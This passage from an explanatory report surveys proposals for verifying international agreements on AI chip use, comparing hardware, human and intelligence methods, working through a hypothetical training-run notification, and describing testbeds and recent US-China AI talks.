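- nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rules.

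They then describe six layers. A complete version of any one layer would have its own mechanism for each task, so it could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log traces of each chip's activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
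| Analog sensors | Compare power use and similar readings with declared work that a trusted machine has re-run | Someone has to make and install the sensors and build the trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Depends on how well people can lie |
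| National intelligence | Collect evidence through human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can hardly check it |

States could use the last three layers soon. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how effective they would be. A determined state could probably get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified and conclude that states could eventually build all six layers. Most of those solutions still have to be built and tested.

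Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. Network taps and analog sensors both need physical protection and a trusted cluster to analyse what they record. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both work badly against a small, loyal team, so a state that keeps its secret project small weakens both layers. Intelligence work is the most independent layer because it does not need the other state's consent, but a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show its evidence to others.

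This scheme has no separate inspection layer and uses satellite images only as a supplement. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not apply to smaller users. Baker and colleagues chose this scope partly to limit abuse, since a system that monitors all computing could centralise information and power. Where a monitoring device can also shut chips down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

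### What the Oxford report considers verifiable

The Oxford Martin School report, whose lead author is Ben Harack, compares types of agreement rather than methods. Its authors deliberately assumed that verification would be difficult, so that their conclusions would survive technical and political change. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres will need monitoring too.
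- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Even so, they found that states could already verify many agreements without speculative technology.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
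|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

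The agreements that states could verify today require little or no checking of computation. For example, states that pool resources in a joint institution can see how it uses them. The political limits apply because a state that shares chips or knowledge must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. The notification agreement between two rivals belongs with the rules for data centres, which the authors consider unverifiable today.

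One proposal for verifying data-centre rules within a few years is to install simple, narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and to build a separate data centre that both sides have checked. This jointly checked data centre would run tests on secret material without revealing it. Cankaya's small trusted clusters would serve a similar purpose.

The second main finding is that some activities will remain very hard to verify. Weapons are the clearest case, because they move around and armies will not let a rival examine the software that controls them. The third finding is that near-term research and policy can make later agreements more realistic by reducing their cost and the risk of exposing secrets. The authors give the example of the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles gave negotiators more options and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces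 Treaty possible.

### Where the overall assessments differ

Three other overviews reach conclusions that seem to conflict with these two. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs in 2024. Ansari's overview and *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, came out in 2026. All five overviews start from AI chips.

| Overview | Usable now | Time for the rest | New AI chips needed? | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
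| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | No date; depends on open problems | Not for taps and sensors | Hardware layers that a state can still circumvent |
| Oxford Martin School | Agreements to share or pool | A few years for data-centre rules | No, but separate devices | Weapons and other mobile devices |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections | Years for most methods | Not if inspectors have access | Identifying what chips do when the owner wants to hide it |
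| Ansari | Administrative tools and inspections | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to install | Yes, for the key treaty mechanisms | The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Control of declared chips and new production | Not estimated | No | Finding hidden chips as the threshold falls |

Much of the disagreement about timing comes from different assumptions about access. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that inspectors have continuous access to every declared chip and can cut power to the whole facility if they are still unsure what the chips are doing. This would prevent violations today, but it would also stop permitted work. The Oxford group and Baker and colleagues want data centres to keep running, sometimes on secret projects, without revealing those projects to a rival. That is harder, which is why they call for years of research. Scher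 and Thiergart, who are in between, think verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, provided that political leaders strongly support it and accept inspectors.

The overviews differ on the need for new chips mainly because they consider different equipment. Ansari concentrates on functions inside the chip, which owners get only by buying new chips. The Oxford devices, network taps and power sensors can go into existing data centres. The readiness of FlexHEG, which puts a guarantee processor beside the AI chip, depends on the version. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari rates FlexHEG as still requiring research and development. Both could be right, because an early version may work without being strong enough to resist a state.

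A method's readiness also depends on the assumed adversary, so a method can be ready for a regulator but years away from being ready for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and the Oxford authors all assume that the prover may be a government with large resources. For agreements that need more assurance than domestic regulation does, Ansari prefers protected processors to the counters already in chips.

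Most of the disagreement about the weakest point comes from different assumptions about the size of the violation. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for months, and satellites have a fair chance of finding a hidden site of 10,000 chips. The Oxford paper assumes that small sites matter too. Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens as the amount of computation needed for a violation shrinks, and divide the problem into three parts: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it. All eight proposals they compare include measures for the first part, but two include none for the last.

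Secret chip factories could also become feasible if less advanced chips were enough for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these factories to remain easier to find than the small data centres that would use their chips, so hidden data centres would still become unmanageable first.

### Sceptics of near-term verification

Some people who favour slowing AI development doubt that rivals could verify a slowdown soon. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) summarises their argument before replying to it. These sceptics argue that countries will reject any monitoring that exposes their secrets, and that the technology for protecting those secrets is not yet robust. They add that a government could cheat by extracting keys from its chips or faking the work the chips report. They conclude that an agreement may have to wait for years of research.

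The commentary proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would need no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change them. They could also question employees and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations. The companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes.

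Inspectors with this much access could check rules that a power sensor cannot, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research without human direction, because they could see what a job was for as well as how much computation it used. The commentary accepts that each side would learn the other's trade secrets, but argues that this would change little, because employees move between companies, and states can already steal research through hacking or bribery.

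This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can work without better technology. It is less convincing about secrets, because a standing right to read all of a rival's research would give access without the effort it takes to steal even some of it. A military laboratory would be especially unlikely to agree. The inspectors would also depend on records that the company controls. When METR's investigators visited OpenAI in 2026, they received incomplete data even though the company cooperated.

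The commentary also assumes that auditing chip suppliers would reveal how many chips exist, so that no large project could stay hidden. That may become true of new chips, but the public estimates of smuggling show how uncertain the number of existing chips is. Whole-lab inspection would help most with companies that both governments already know about.

Cankaya responds to the sceptics differently, by keeping the technology but lowering the demands on it. The proposed system relies on guards, random sampling and several overlapping checks, so no chip has to withstand every attack. The design also requires that operators be able to add the system to existing data centres in weeks or months, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet this requirement.

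### Following one notification

The agreement to notify a rival of training runs above 10^26 FLOP shows how the layers could work together. In this hypothetical example, a state declares a data centre with 40,000 H100s. It plans to use 36,000 of them for a 90-day run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the rest to answer chatbot requests.

1. **Declaration.** The state lists its chips and sends a notice before the run starts. It also commits to the code, data and starting weights by sending their hashes.
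2. **Counting.** Inspectors compare a sample of serial numbers with the list and with sales records. They install power sensors and check that the network taps are correctly connected.
3. **Recording.** During the run, the sensors record how the chips use power and the taps send the verifier hashes of the network traffic. The host keeps the traffic itself.
4. **Sampling.** The verifier picks a few hundred records at random, and trusted machines in a sealed room repeat that work.
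5. **Accounting.** At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could have done about 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP. The declared run and 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP of chatbot work leave 0.04 × 10^26 unexplained.

Even if the chips really achieved 50 per cent utilisation, the unexplained compute would be about 0.36 × 10^26 FLOP, too little for a second run above the threshold. But three such sites together would have enough, so the verifier also has to look for connections between sites.

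Now suppose the power sensors show signs of training on 2,000 of the chatbot chips for two weeks. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could have performed about 10^24 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the threshold. The activity cannot be a violation by itself, but it could be part of a larger run spread over many sites.

The verifier first asks for an explanation. The host might say that engineers adjusted the chatbot and entered the work in the wrong category. The host can then supply the original data behind the matching hashes, and the trusted machines can repeat the work. If the results agree, the verifier corrects the accounts and closes the case.

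If they disagree, inspectors visit the racks, examine the cables and seals, and interview the engineers separately. The host might have to switch off the 2,000 chips while the verifier checks whether other sites show similar activity. A government would have much better grounds for penalties if the power readings, the failed re-runs and an engineer's account all pointed to the same hidden project.

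The parties need to agree on these steps beforehand. Cankaya warns that the checks will not deter a cheater who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every error as cheating. The false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction shows the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence. Cankaya wants engineers to run tests to learn which faults commonly cause false alarms, and negotiators to write a procedure that always ends by attributing an anomaly to either error or malice.

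None of these steps covers a site that the state never declared. Finding one would take outside evidence and perhaps a challenge inspection. The regime would therefore be much better at checking the notices a state sends than at detecting that a notice is missing.

Stricter rules would need more detailed evidence. Cankaya discusses an agreement that allows only approved AI systems and bans certain uses of them, such as fraud. A verifier could learn almost nothing about compliance with those rules from a FLOP total, so it would have to identify each piece of work.

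### Who is testing and paying

The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing the most complete adversarial test of such a combination. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site inside a government-funded research institute, which will also supply the red team that tries to defeat the system. The red team chooses its own tests without showing Lucid the plan, and the two sides have to agree on how to publish the results, including failures, before testing starts.

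The first test covers two servers with eight H100s each. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. A separate module starts before the server, checks its firmware and signs its power readings. A special network card restricts the traffic and records its pattern but not its contents. Another device compares this evidence and the processors' attestations with a signed list of declared jobs, then issues a receipt. The red team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings and tamper with the hardware, among other attacks.

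One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. At the 40,000-chip site in the example, a 10 per cent error would be about 0.12 × 10^26 FLOP, small enough for the notification rule. At a site the size of SpaceX's Colossus 2, it would be about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, enough to hide four notifiable runs.

Lucid expects the project to take 18 months. It concedes that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, that the system cannot detect undeclared chips, and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty. Its plan contains no test results.

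Lucid Computing also offers researchers free use of a test area in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the area has one equipment cabinet and may not include any AI chips. It is meant for testing power, network and physical monitoring.

Other groups have results for individual parts. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the connections between chips distinguished training from inference. Besides its re-execution pilot, Amodo has built a prototype that imposes such limits inside a server rack. Both Amodo and Ulyssean have built prototype network taps. On the maturity scale, these results move limits imposed by network equipment from "proposed" to "demonstrated", while limits built into the chips remain "proposed".

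Amodo also publishes a progress report on the field, which Lucid Computing cites to explain its own priorities. The algorithms for re-executing work have advanced considerably, but Amodo rates the security of the machines that run them, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Adversarial testing of re-execution had not begun.

Published cost figures are mostly targets or estimates for single components. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. The lower target may be difficult to meet, since Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's price.

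Some public money supports the Lucid project through its host institute, although Lucid's plan does not identify the institute or give a budget. Baker and colleagues list government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA (the US military's research agency) as possible funders of wider research. They also suggest that NIST could hold a contest in which entrants try to defeat proposed designs. On 28 July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request.

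Researchers also need to know which rules their tools will have to verify. Amodo has asked governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can verify several kinds of rule and others only one.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that they had just held another round. Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) announced that the two countries would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue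 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

An incident channel could be useful in a verification regime, because states need to be able to ask each other about an anomaly before accusing anyone. By itself, it would not give either side access to data centres or a way to check the other's answers.

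Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Publicly, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

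The most specific result concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no arrangement for verifying this. Designing one would be difficult, since the Oxford authors expect less progress on military AI than in any other area, even after five years of serious effort.

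Joint research might be an easier place to start. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing advances in AI testing and safety. Although the United States may lead in this work, Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, and Chinese regulators have years of experience with mandatory registration and testing of models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI, but cautions that governments need to weigh the risks of each project. A joint test of a network tap or a trusted cluster would be especially valuable, because each side needs to be sure that the other has not hidden anything in the equipment.

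Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
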